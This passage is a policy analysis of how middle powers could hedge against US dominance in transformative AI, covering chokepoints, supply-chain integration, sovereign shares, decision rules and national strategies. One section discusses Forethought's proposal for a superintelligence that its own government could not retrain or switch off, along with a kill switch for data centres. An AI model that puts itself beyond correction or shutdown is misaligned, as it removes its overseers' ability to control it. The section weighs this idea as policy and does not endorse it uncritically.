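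In an early essay on bottlenecks, Leicht takes a broader view of what is scarce. As intelligence gets cheaper, whatever it can't replace becomes more valuable, including factories, robots and industrial data. He compares AI to a multiplier on a country's industrial capacity. If the United States and China are racing to raise the multiplier, an ally can offer more capacity to multiply. If AI doubles what a factory produces, for example, an ally's factories add twice as much to the alliance as before. Leicht accepts that AI might let the United States build its own factories quickly, which would weaken the argument.

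New chokepoints take a long time to create. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, has been operating since 1987. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). A country that expects transformative AI soon therefore has to rely on chokepoints that already exist. Chatham House advises governments to look for one or two niches where they are already strong, and to give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers.

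To use a chokepoint, a country must be able to withstand American retaliation. Brookings expects that even a coalition that made no threats might face new conditions on its purchases of advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, and pressure through security alliances. American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings therefore advises against using chokepoints as threats, and hopes that making the two sides' dependence on each other more visible will restrain both.

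American retaliation would also work faster. Washington cut off two models within hours. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had. South Korea could do more immediate harm by withholding memory chips, but existing data centres would keep running. If the leading developers' computing power would otherwise triple in a year, stopping every new chip for three months would leave them with about a quarter less than they had planned, while their former customers might have no frontier AI at all.

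A country should therefore have stored models, spare chips and alternative suppliers before making such a threat. Even then, the threat is useful mainly if takeoff lasts years. On the interview podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed how much leverage ASML gives the Netherlands and why middle powers may have only a few years to act.

### Leicht and Caffarra on integration

The sharpest dispute about leverage is over mutual dependence, a way to gain leverage without threats. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that shared values have proved too weak to hold the Western alliance together, and that mutual dependence would be more reliable. He told 80,000 Hours that the whole alliance should integrate its supply chains, with each country doing what it is good at.

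His later essay *Alliance Engine* applies this to industry, according to the economist Cristina Caffarra, who attacks it at length. American developers would supply models, and European manufacturers would supply factories, expertise and data. European governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Each side would then need the other, so both would keep a share of the growth. The essay also concedes that hosting foreign data centres is not a geopolitical strategy by itself.

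Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that this would move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that the side with more bargaining power gets most of the profit, and that bargaining power depends on what each side could do without the other. Once a factory runs on one company's model and servers, it has no good alternative. She adds that a contract won't protect the factory, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

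Suppose an American model would raise a German machine-maker's profits by €100 million a year, and an open model would raise them by €60 million. If the machine-maker and the American developer split the €40 million difference evenly, the machine-maker pays €20 million a year and keeps €80 million. Some years later, it has rebuilt its factory around the American model, and the disruption of switching means the open model would add only €10 million. The difference is now €90 million, and splitting it evenly leaves the machine-maker with €55 million.

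Leicht's mechanism would recover some of the loss. If the American company has also invested in the partnership and would lose €30 million a year by leaving, the machine-maker's share rises from €55 million to €70 million, which is still less than the €80 million it had before integration. In this example, the machine-maker would do best by keeping the cost of switching low.

Caffarra's argument also has a precedent in the European companies that built businesses on American search engines and app stores, believing that app stores and apps depended on each other equally. But there were two app stores and about two million apps, so the stores set the terms. There are far fewer makers of advanced machine tools than of apps, so an individual manufacturer may have more leverage than an app developer did, but only while its knowledge stays scarce.

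Caffarra fears that Europe would give that knowledge away. To be useful, a model would need access to a company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins. She doubts that the information would stay in Europe, even if the contract required it. Technical safeguards could help. Brookings describes methods that let companies train a shared model without moving raw data out of their factories. But even if the data stay there, the supplier may learn enough from working with many manufacturers to advise their competitors.

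Caffarra is more persuasive about the danger of dependence than about her remedy, which is for Europe to build its own chips, data centres and models. She points to open-weight models as evidence that Europe need not depend on American ones. But the best open models are Chinese, and a European stack would take years to build, which is too long if transformative AI is close. A compromise is for companies to integrate American models, but only in systems that they can move to another model and another cloud. They would gain slightly less from each model but keep an alternative. Leicht's proposal looks best if AI improves so fast that waiting for a European supplier would be ruinous. If AI is an ordinary technology, open models will be good enough and Europe will have time to build, so Caffarra's proposal looks best.

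### Public shares in AI companies

A country that can't keep AI profits at home can buy shares in the companies that earn them. If those companies raise their fees, their profits rise too, and the country gets some of the money back through dividends and higher share prices. A public fund could spend this money on pensions or use it to replace lost taxes on wages.

A full hedge would be expensive. If a country provides 2 percent of the AI companies' revenue, and the companies keep 40 percent of their revenue as profit, the country would have to own 5 percent of them for its share of the profits to equal what it pays. If the companies were worth $5 trillion in total, that stake would cost $250 billion, or about an eighth of South Korea's annual output. A smaller stake would recover proportionately less. But a stake in a listed company, unlike a data centre, takes only days to buy, and the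 fund can sell it later.

Norway comes closest to having such a hedge already. Its oil fund, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main public fund, owns shares in thousands of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The UAE's state-backed MGX is investing more directly, through a joint venture with France to build AI data centres worth more than $30 billion.

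The Bennett School describes Britain's Sovereign AI unit as a venture capital firm that helps companies grow, and gives the example of its investment in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. This may be good industrial policy, but a stake in British start-ups is a weak hedge against American dominance. If American companies take the start-ups' customers, the stake loses value just when Britain needs the money.

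Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in the leading AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. The investment would help with decisions the companies make themselves, such as whom to serve when chips are scarce. But it could not have stopped the June order, which Anthropic obeyed despite opposing it.

Shares pay best if growth is explosive, suppliers keep much of the gains and governments still respect foreigners' property. If AI disappoints, a fund that bought at high prices may lose heavily, as investors in internet companies did after 2000. The country can tolerate that loss if the fund is modest, because AI that disappoints will have done it little harm. In the worst case, a government with a decisive strategic advantage could tax foreign shareholders heavily or take their shares.

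### Expertise that gives early warning

A team of government experts can tell ministers when the assumptions behind their strategy stop being true. Britain has had such a team, the AI Security Institute, since 2023, and it has tested Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Economic statistics would be a poor substitute because they could give the warning too late.

The value of a warning depends on what a government still has time to do. A month is enough to download the best open model and test whether hospitals can run on it, and a year is enough to renegotiate contracts and perhaps buy chips. A British data centre takes 34 months from approval, so even two years' notice would be too short to build one. The experts need to look for early signs, such as AI doing more of the research inside AI companies, and ministers need to decide in advance how they will respond.

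An institute like this costs little compared with a data centre, and a country can set one up in a year or two if it can hire the people. It also gives the country something to offer other countries. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research grant applications, lists independent testing among the roles that middle powers can play. Chatham House recommends that even a country fully aligned with a superpower keep enough experts to evaluate foreign systems, because it may one day need to end that alignment.

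The experts see only what companies show them. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders test it, and that model matters most in a fast takeoff. Testing can also give Washington a better reason to withhold a model from an ally, if the ally's experts prove that the model is dangerous.

### Agreements to limit development

Slower development would give a country more time for every other hedge. It would also make a six-month lag behind the leader far less dangerous.

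Middle powers have begun to seek such agreements. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight.

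Neither step slows anyone down yet. The Paris Call could still help with early warning if its signatories share alerts. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to co-operate and that Britain should help them. Astralis Foundation suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties who check that others are keeping an agreement. The United States and China might each accept Swiss or Singaporean inspectors more readily than the other's.

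Diplomacy to limit AI development takes few resources, but a binding agreement would need both superpowers to join and would probably take years. Forethought thinks middle powers should demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but expects that the United States may refuse, especially if the risk of losing control of AI looks low. A pause would also be temporary. Limits are most useful if takeoff would otherwise be fast or AI would be hard to control. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, strict limits mainly delay useful products. Limits could also preserve the leaders' advantage if they prevented followers, too, from training large models.

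### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought designed its plan for the American-dominated future it predicts. In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving itself. They secure access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, host data centres, buy shares and build up their industry. In return, they help the United States compete with China.

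Middle powers also need an alternative in case the United States refuses, and the only one Forethought sees is being willing to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what most politicians would now consider. This option is least credible for Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection against China, although they have some of the most valuable supplies to withhold.

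A deal to exchange chips for access could collapse once the United States has superintelligence and no longer needs the chips. Forethought's answer is a "kill switch" that would give allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This might make the deal last, but the United States would have to leave its most valuable assets open to foreign attack. An ally could also use the switch by mistake or lose control of it.

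The second stage applies if middle powers lose their leverage. They would insist that any superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not use its AI to conquer them. Forethought argues that the United States would give up little, since it does not want to conquer its allies, and that in exchange they would trade with it and leave its data centres alone. A more demanding version of the proposal would also have the AI guarantee other countries equal access to frontier models.

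Forethought itself has serious doubts about this. The promise would bind only if the United States could not break it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing a new law or bombing its own data centres. In effect, the country would permanently hand over political and military power to a machine, which Forethought says might "seem insane" to Americans. To verify the promise, other countries would need to know not only how the AI was trained but also whether Americans, with the help of any other AI, could ever overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

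Forethought therefore expects a gradual version, if any, in which AI with these limits takes on more and more responsibility. Middle powers can start now by asking to see the documents that set out how AI in the American government should behave, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. These requests take little effort and are reasonable even for a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Middle powers will lose influence as the American lead grows, so if they wait for proof of superintelligence, their requests will be less likely to succeed.

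The plan would succeed if either stage worked. If the first stage had a 30 percent chance of success, the second had a 20 percent chance, and the two were independent, the plan would have a 44 percent chance. The true figure would be lower, because both stages depend on the United States needing its allies. Forethought also worries that alarming middle powers about superintelligence could speed up the race, and that a world with several strong powers might be more likely to go to war than a world with one.

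### Hedges in an ordinary future, and conflicts between them

Leicht recommends investing in bottlenecks partly because doing so will make a country stronger even if AI disappoints. The other hedges vary widely in how much they would help in that case.

| Hedge | What a country keeps if AI proves ordinary |
|---|---|
| Several suppliers and joint buying | Lower prices and easier switching |
| Hosting | Faster permits and a better grid, but perhaps some half-empty data centres |
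| Scarce supplies | Stronger export industries |
| Public shares | A normal investment, or a loss if it bought at high prices |
| Expertise | Better purchasing and safer software |
| Limits on development | Incident reports, and possibly needless delays |
| A superintelligence that respects sovereignty | Almost nothing, though asking for it costs little |

Expertise and easy switching are the safest choices because they cost little and would be useful in nearly every future. Hosting and joint buying need more care because a government can spend billions on capacity that nobody wants.

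Some hedges also work against each other. A government that threatens to withhold chip-making machines puts its access contracts at risk. A government that owns a large stake in AI companies loses money if its diplomats win a pause, so it may stop asking for one. Data centres compete with a country's own factories for electricity, which could slow the adoption that the hedges are meant to protect. Forethought's recommendations include both supporting American foreign policy and building a relationship with China, but doing too much of either weakens the other.

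The United States may make governments choose between being its favoured customer and joining a group that could bargain with it. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which said signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft never named China, and its wording could also cover a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Governments might face this choice if the department sent the letter, but Reuters could not establish whether it would.

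## Choosing a strategy when the kind of AI future is unknown

Each hedge works best in a different future, and a government has to pay for most of them before it knows which future it will get. It therefore needs a way to choose among them that doesn't depend on predicting the future correctly.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

In an October 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil sort possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

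In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. More computing power keeps bringing large gains, developers learn to block distillation, and US export controls preserve the American lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the beginnings of this in the June 2026 cutoff and in the US government's decision that month to temporarily keep OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. They expect that if models become far better at cyberattacks and military work, allies will lobby for special access, mainly for government agencies, while the public gets very little. They think the best option for some middle powers is a position in the AI supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that makes the United States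 reluctant to cut them off.

The table below covers all four combinations. Only the last row follows Carnegie's account, and the others are based on the evidence above about access, takeoff and adoption.

| Progress | Premium | What a middle power mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Engineers, better procurement and reformed regulators, because good models are cheap and there is time to use them |
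| Fast | Small | Institutions that can change quickly, and strong cyber defence, because rivals and criminals have good models too |
| Slow | Large | Dependable contracts and joint bargaining, and perhaps a joint frontier project, because there is time to finish one |
| Fast | Large | Something the United States can't easily replace, acquired in advance |

The four combinations are not equally likely. Winter-Levy and his co-authors point out that if progress depends on huge amounts of computing power, it may both be fast and favour the leader. Fast progress widens the premium in another way. On Mozilla's figures, if closed models started to double their task length every three months, open developers would have to cut their delay from 4.4 months to 2.4 to stop the gap in ability from growing. Fast progress with a small premium therefore requires followers to shorten their delay while the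 leaders speed up.

Expert opinion doesn't settle which combination to expect. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. For 2035, 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, and 54 percent expected dozens. Only 10 percent chose a score near the middle of the scale. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. Most of the respondents who gave a location were in North America, so the survey is weak evidence of what middle powers expect. A Stanford memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, is closer to the view of the 54 percent, since it describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads.

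Scenarios also become outdated quickly. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data limits progress, and Europe catches up by building on open models. AI progressed much faster than that in 2026. A plateau could still come later, but a government that had planned around the Plateau scenario would already have needed a new plan.

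Sullivan and Feldman also consider whether China races or holds back, and they advise policymakers to think in probabilities along each axis. According to a summary of their essay by the Observatorio Global at UDLAP, a Mexican university, they recommend choosing a most likely case and then testing policies against more dangerous ones. This is sensible, but it leaves open how likely a dangerous future must be before a government should spend money preparing for it.

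### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple rule gives a rough answer. A measure is worth buying if

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance of a future in which countries that don't build frontier models suffer a lasting loss, r is how much the measure lowers the chance of that loss in such a future, L is the size of the loss, and c is the measure's total cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is a permanent 10 percent of national income. Discounted at 5 percent a year, its present value is 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or two years' national income.

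| Measure | Cost (share of one year's GDP) | Cut in the chance of loss | p has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| A joint frontier project | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| The same project with short timelines | 2% | 1% | 100% |

With short timelines, the project breaks even only if the dangerous future is certain, so it never produces a net gain. The 2 percent is roughly what the joint project Leicht described to Reed would cost its likely founders. The values of r are guesses, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

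Shorter timelines tend to raise p and lower r, so averages mislead here as they did for access. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely. If timelines are short, p is 60 percent and r is 1 percent. If they are long, p is 20 percent and r is 5 percent. A planner who multiplies the average p (40 percent) by the average r (3 percent) and by L gets a benefit of 2.4 percent of GDP and decides to build. Multiplying p, r and L for each timeline and then averaging the results gives 1.6 percent, which is less than the project costs. The planner's estimate is too high because the project works better under long timelines, when the country is less likely to need it.

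The hedge's threshold of 5 percent is fairly sensitive to assumptions about time. If the loss begins in ten years, L falls to about 1.2 years' GDP and p has to exceed 8 percent. If the loss begins now and the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, L rises to 3.3 years' GDP and p only has to exceed 3 percent. Recurring costs matter most. A hedge that costs 1 percent of GDP every year forever has a total cost of 20 percent of a year's GDP, and wouldn't be worth it even if p were close to 100 percent.

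Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a similar formula for the danger that AI kills everyone. The amount worth spending, as a ratio to consumption, is the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of what is at stake. With cautious values for each, he gets

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The figure of 180 comes from official US values for a life, which imply that an average person's remaining years are worth about 180 times their annual consumption. In the full model's baseline case, optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8 percent of GDP. Spending is not worthwhile mainly when the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it.

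Much depends on L. Jones counts lives and gets 180 years of consumption, while counting a tenth of income, as in the example above, gives two years of GDP. Jones also assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, which surely holds for middle powers too. A first team of experts or a first stored model probably reduces the risk more per dollar than the last data centre in a frontier project.

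### Expected value, regret and options

The thresholds above come from maximizing expected value, which means weighting each outcome by its probability and picking the choice with the highest average. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out two alternatives for people who don't believe they can assign probabilities. Maximin picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each choice with the best choice in the same future and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

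The next table uses the hedge and the project with long timelines, and assumes that their benefits can be added together. Each figure is the difference from adoption alone, as a percentage of a year's GDP.

| Strategy | Ordinary future | Dangerous future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption alone | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| With the hedge | −1 | +19 | 8 |
| With the project | −2 | +8 | 19 |
| With both | −3 | +27 | 3 |

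A government maximizing expected value would choose adoption alone if p is below 5 percent, add the hedge if p is between 5 and 20 percent, and add both the hedge and the frontier project if p is higher. Under minimax regret, it would add both whatever p is. A government that puts p at 10 percent would therefore add the hedge under either method, but the frontier project only under minimax regret. If timelines are short, the project's benefits only equal its costs even in the dangerous future, so the government would reject it under both methods.

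Minimax regret doesn't use explicit probabilities, but in a case this simple it gives the same answer as assuming that the two futures are equally likely. Under the rule, a measure is worth taking whenever its cost is less than half its benefit in the dangerous future. Expected value gives the same threshold when that future has a 50 percent probability. Someone who thinks lasting loss is very unlikely therefore has good reason to object to the rule.

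Maximin is more extreme than minimax regret. Suppose a measure costs 15 percent of a year's GDP and is worth 16 percent in the dangerous future but nothing otherwise. A government using maximin would adopt the measure because it improves the worst case by 1 percent of GDP. A government using minimax regret would reject it, because the largest possible regret is 15 percent of GDP with the measure and only 1 percent without it.

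Regret has a more attractive feature when a government can divide its budget. Suppose each dollar spent on adoption returns between $2 and $4, and each dollar spent on hedges returns between nothing and $3. Maximin puts everything into adoption, and so does expected value if the planner uses the middle of each range. Manski's formula for minimax regret gives hedges a share of

(3 − 2) ÷ [(3 − 2) + (4 − 0)] = 20 percent.

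With this split, the worst shortfall is 80 cents per dollar of budget whichever turns out better, compared with $1 if everything goes to adoption. This is a reasonable argument for putting adoption first and spending some money on hedges. It doesn't support a frontier project, because a fifth of such a project is worth much less than a fifth of the value of a complete one. The formula is also sensitive to extreme claims. If one adviser argues that hedges might return $12, the share for hedges jumps to 71 percent, even if everyone else thinks that return is very unlikely.

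Climate economists have used minimax regret for similar problems. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives possible policies from 100 versions of the models that link the economy to the climate, then ranks the policies by their largest regret across all 100. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model and uses regret only for the choice between models, where experts don't agree on the odds. The results support faster cuts in emissions.

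AI strategy has far fewer than 100 published models to compare, so a simpler approach suits a finance ministry better: change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, reports that this is the most common approach. In the example, the hedge pays under most of the variations above, but the project stops paying as soon as r falls or p drops below 20 percent.

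Option value is what a government gains by being able to decide later. Suppose p is 10 percent. Building a frontier project now loses 1 percent of a year's GDP on average, since the expected benefit is 1 percent and the cost is 2 percent. Instead, the coalition could spend 0.1 percent on drafting the company's rules, reserving sites and planning grid connections, and wait a year to learn whether the dangerous future is coming. On Leicht's guess about rising prices, the project would by then cost 2.9 percent. The average gain is

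10% × (10% − 2.9%) − 0.1% ≈ 0.6% of GDP.

Preparing is better than both building at once and doing nothing, because the coalition pays for the full project only if it proves necessary. But waiting a year may make the project less effective. If r falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, the gain shrinks to 0.2 percent, and if it falls to 1 percent, the preparations are a waste of money. With p at 30 percent and r falling to 3 percent, building at once is slightly better than preparing. Option value is the expected value of a plan that includes later decisions, not a competing criterion. People often leave it out because they compare only what a government could do today.

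The same reasoning applies to adoption. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the costs are irreversible. A hospital can cancel an AI contract, but it can't easily bring back the staff who knew how to run its records without AI. Keeping a few of them for several years costs little and makes it easier to go back.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors also advise governments to keep their options open, but they warn that those who wait for total clarity may be too late. Their examples are Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and China, which built infrastructure for electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both bets were very successful. Other governments made large industrial bets that failed, so these two successes are weak evidence of how often a middle power should make one.

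### Objections

All these calculations need a value for p, or at least a list of futures worth taking seriously. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but AI has neither a suitable record nor a reliable theory. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the most skilled general forecasters put it close to zero. They still disagreed this much after months of trying to persuade one another. Forecasters' track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one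 common scoring rule, it could take about a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who is accurate except that they never give a probability below 1 percent.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know that p is 7 percent and not 4. It is weaker here than for extinction, because there are past cases of countries falling behind technological leaders and of suppliers cutting off customers. A government that turns down the hedge in the example is acting as though p were below 5 percent, even if it refuses to give a number. It would be better to state that assumption openly so that others can challenge it.

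Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations are close to the cheaper hedges. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they favor policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and technical expertise in government. They put promoting open models in a separate group because it helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still promote open models cautiously, while improving governments' readiness to change course. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise recommends quick reactions over "the false comfort of prediction".

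Another objection is that a large enough L makes almost any measure look worthwhile. If the loss is national independence and someone values that at 200 years' GDP, the hedge is worth its cost when p is above one in 2,000, and even the frontier project with short timelines is worth its cost when p is above 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that cost-benefit analysis tends to reach absurd conclusions when it allows infinite losses, and very large finite losses cause much the same problem.

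A huge L also magnifies any harm a measure does. Suppose the frontier project provokes sabotage or speeds up the race, and this raises the chance of the loss in the dangerous future by 0.1 percentage points. If L is 200 years' GDP, that harm equals 20 percent of a year's GDP in that future, ten times what the project costs. When the stakes are this high, a measure's cost matters much less than whether it makes the country safer, and nobody can be sure that a frontier project would.

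The size of the loss also depends on what it is measured against. Under the American dominance that Forethought predicts, a middle power that kept its access to AI might be several times richer than it is today, even though that future sounds like a catastrophic loss. It would then mainly lose power, which GDP measures poorly.

Supporters of adoption also make the more practical objection that hedges could divert engineers' and ministers' attention from it. The cost c should include any resulting loss. In the earlier example of a country whose gains from AI rise to 10 percent of output, delaying adoption by a year costs 10 percent of one year's GDP in total. If a frontier project delays adoption by three months, it adds 2.5 percent of GDP to the project's cost of 2 percent, and p then has to exceed 45 percent instead of 20. A hedge that delays adoption by one month needs p above 9 percent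 instead of 5. Some hedges, such as government experts who can tell a good model from a bad one, speed adoption up, so their true cost may be close to zero.

Finally, an option has value only if the government will use it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, finds that researchers have classified countries' positions well but have written less about how institutions revise those positions as technologies and dependencies change. Governments find it hard to cancel a national model after years of announcements, or to leave a supplier after reorganising ministries around it.

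This weakens the case for waiting but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, preparing for a frontier project costs 0.1 percent of GDP and is worth about 0.7 percent if the government acts on the warning. Preparing is therefore worthwhile if the government has at least a one-in-seven chance of acting in time. If a year's delay also cuts r to 3 percent, the required chance rises to about one in three, which some coalitions would struggle to reach.

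### Signals for changing strategy

A government is more likely to change course if it decides in advance what would make it do so. The thresholds below are proposals, and each country would have to adjust them.

| Signal | Reading in 2026 | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the best open models trail closed ones | About 3 to 7 months on most tests | 12 months | Put more into access agreements and an allied fallback model |
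| How long foreign customers wait for new American models | Usually no wait, but 19 days without two models in June | 6 months, or a second cutoff | Enlarge the fallback and stop removing manual procedures from essential services |
| Pace of research inside AI companies | About twice the 2024–25 pace at Anthropic | 5 times | Start nothing that takes more than two years, and use existing bargaining power at once |
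| Share of AI's gains that goes to foreign suppliers | Unknown | One sixth | Buy jointly, make switching easier and consider shares in the suppliers |

The one-sixth threshold comes from the earlier example of a builder and an adopter, where payments of that size cancel the adopter's advantage. The threshold for research reflects how long data centres take to build. A large British one takes 34 months, and at five times the 2024–25 pace, AI would make 14 years' worth of progress in that time.

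The second signal has already moved somewhat. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 executive order gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. The essay also reports that in late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and it predicts delays at least as long for future models. There was no such delay a few years ago, though two months is still well short of the proposed threshold.

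Some of these signals are noisy. The lag of open models behind the leading ones changes sharply with each release, so a government should compare models when they come out and wait until two releases in a row cross a threshold before acting. It should also run private tests using real tasks from its hospitals and tax offices. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework for governments, warns that a supplier may change its prices, alter a system's performance or suspend service without notice. Repeating the same tasks every month would show whether foreign customers had started getting a weaker model.

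Other signals are single events. More than 60 percent of the respondents to Brandt and Segal said a government takeover of a frontier laboratory or a serious AI accident would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, and more than 65 percent said a major open release of a frontier model would spread it. A government could treat a takeover as grounds for an immediate review, without waiting for the other signals to change.

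Triggers should cover when to reduce hedges as well as when to add them. If open models stay within six months of the frontier on a country's own tests for two years, and nobody cuts off access, the country can reduce its fallback and spend the money on adoption. Lists of warning signs usually include only reasons to do more, so countries keep adding hedges without removing any.

Most spending on stored models and emergency contracts can wait for a signal, but a country that may need data centres or new chokepoints has to start on them before the evidence is clear. Shares in AI companies are quick to buy, but a government that waited would get much less protection for its money, because most of these signals are public and share prices would rise as soon as the signals changed.

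A country's own choices can also change the readings. Sullivan and Feldman note that American decisions will partly determine which AI future arrives, for instance by making it easier or harder to catch up. Middle powers have less influence, but a coalition that threatened to withhold chip-making machines could provoke the restrictions it feared. Officials should therefore work out how Washington would interpret a response before they include it in a plan. Each threshold needs a named minister and money that parliament has already approved, since a coalition that argues about funding after the warning could easily delay its response by six months.

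## What national AI plans assume about the future of AI

Few governments say publicly whether or when they expect transformative AI. Their plans still depend on what they expect, which often shows in a growth forecast, a target date or a warning about foreign suppliers. Among Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU, only the EU has leaders who have given a date for AI that comes close to human reasoning.

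### Canada

Canada published its plan on 4 June 2026, eight days before the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) takes the adoption-first position, stating that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians". It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034.

The document never mentions AGI, and its figures imply that AI will be an ordinary technology. The government cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, not counting any effect of the strategy. At the top of that range, AI alone would take about 63 years to double what a worker produces in an hour. The government also expects adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031.

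Canada's AI strategy is much more cautious about access. It calls for Canadians to run the country's AI infrastructure under Canadian law, so that no other state can cut it off. It estimates that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and the government is finalising partnerships that could put 0.85 gigawatts, about 15 percent of that, under Canadian control. That would be a substantial fallback for hospitals and ministries, but not for the whole economy. The data centres would also need models to run, and the government plans to support Canadian developers and open-source AI.

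A country can expect AI to be useful but ordinary, forecast modest growth from it, and still prepare for a cutoff, as it would with natural gas. Canada's measures fit that expectation fairly well. The weakest part is the claim that Canada has "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world". The company is Cohere, which Schwab and colleagues don't count as a frontier developer. A minister who believed the claim would overestimate what Canada could do without American models.

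The strategy includes little that would help if AI becomes decisive. The main exception is its support for research on safer models, including work by LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit designing AI to oversee other AI systems.

### Japan

Japan's government describes far more capable AI. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office writes that AI agents are beginning to run entire operations in industry, government and national security, and that "AI creating AI" has become possible. It wants every organisation in the country to redesign its work around AI. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

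According to a footnote in the plan, faster adoption of AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, by 0.2 percentage points. If that lasted until 2040, productivity would be about 3 percent higher than otherwise. Bottlenecks could keep the gain that small, but a government that expected this would have less reason to rebuild every organisation around AI, as the plan proposes. Different people probably wrote the footnote and that proposal. The figure comes from a meeting of two economic councils on 24 June, three weeks before the Cabinet approved the plan.

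This mixture does limited harm because most of Japan's main measures would be useful whichever part is right. The government wants to spread AI through factories and care homes, develop robots, and strengthen the country's position in chips, equipment and materials so that other countries need Japan. About 180,000 government employees already have access to a shared AI platform, and the government wants to keep the platform from depending too much on any one company or model.

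Japan's cyber defence plans are harder to reconcile with its worries about dependence. The government intends to use "highly capable frontier AI" to search critical systems for flaws. Japan would have to import those models, which are the kind foreign governments are most likely to restrict. The government also promises closer co-operation with foreign agencies and AI developers, which may help Japan get access but doesn't guarantee it.

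### South Korea and Britain

South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025. According to Chatham House, South Korea's lead strategist wanted "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning national control of every critical part of the country's AI systems, and saw the US-China contest as a form of "neo-imperialism". That implies a belief that depending on foreign models does lasting harm, even if they are better or cheaper.

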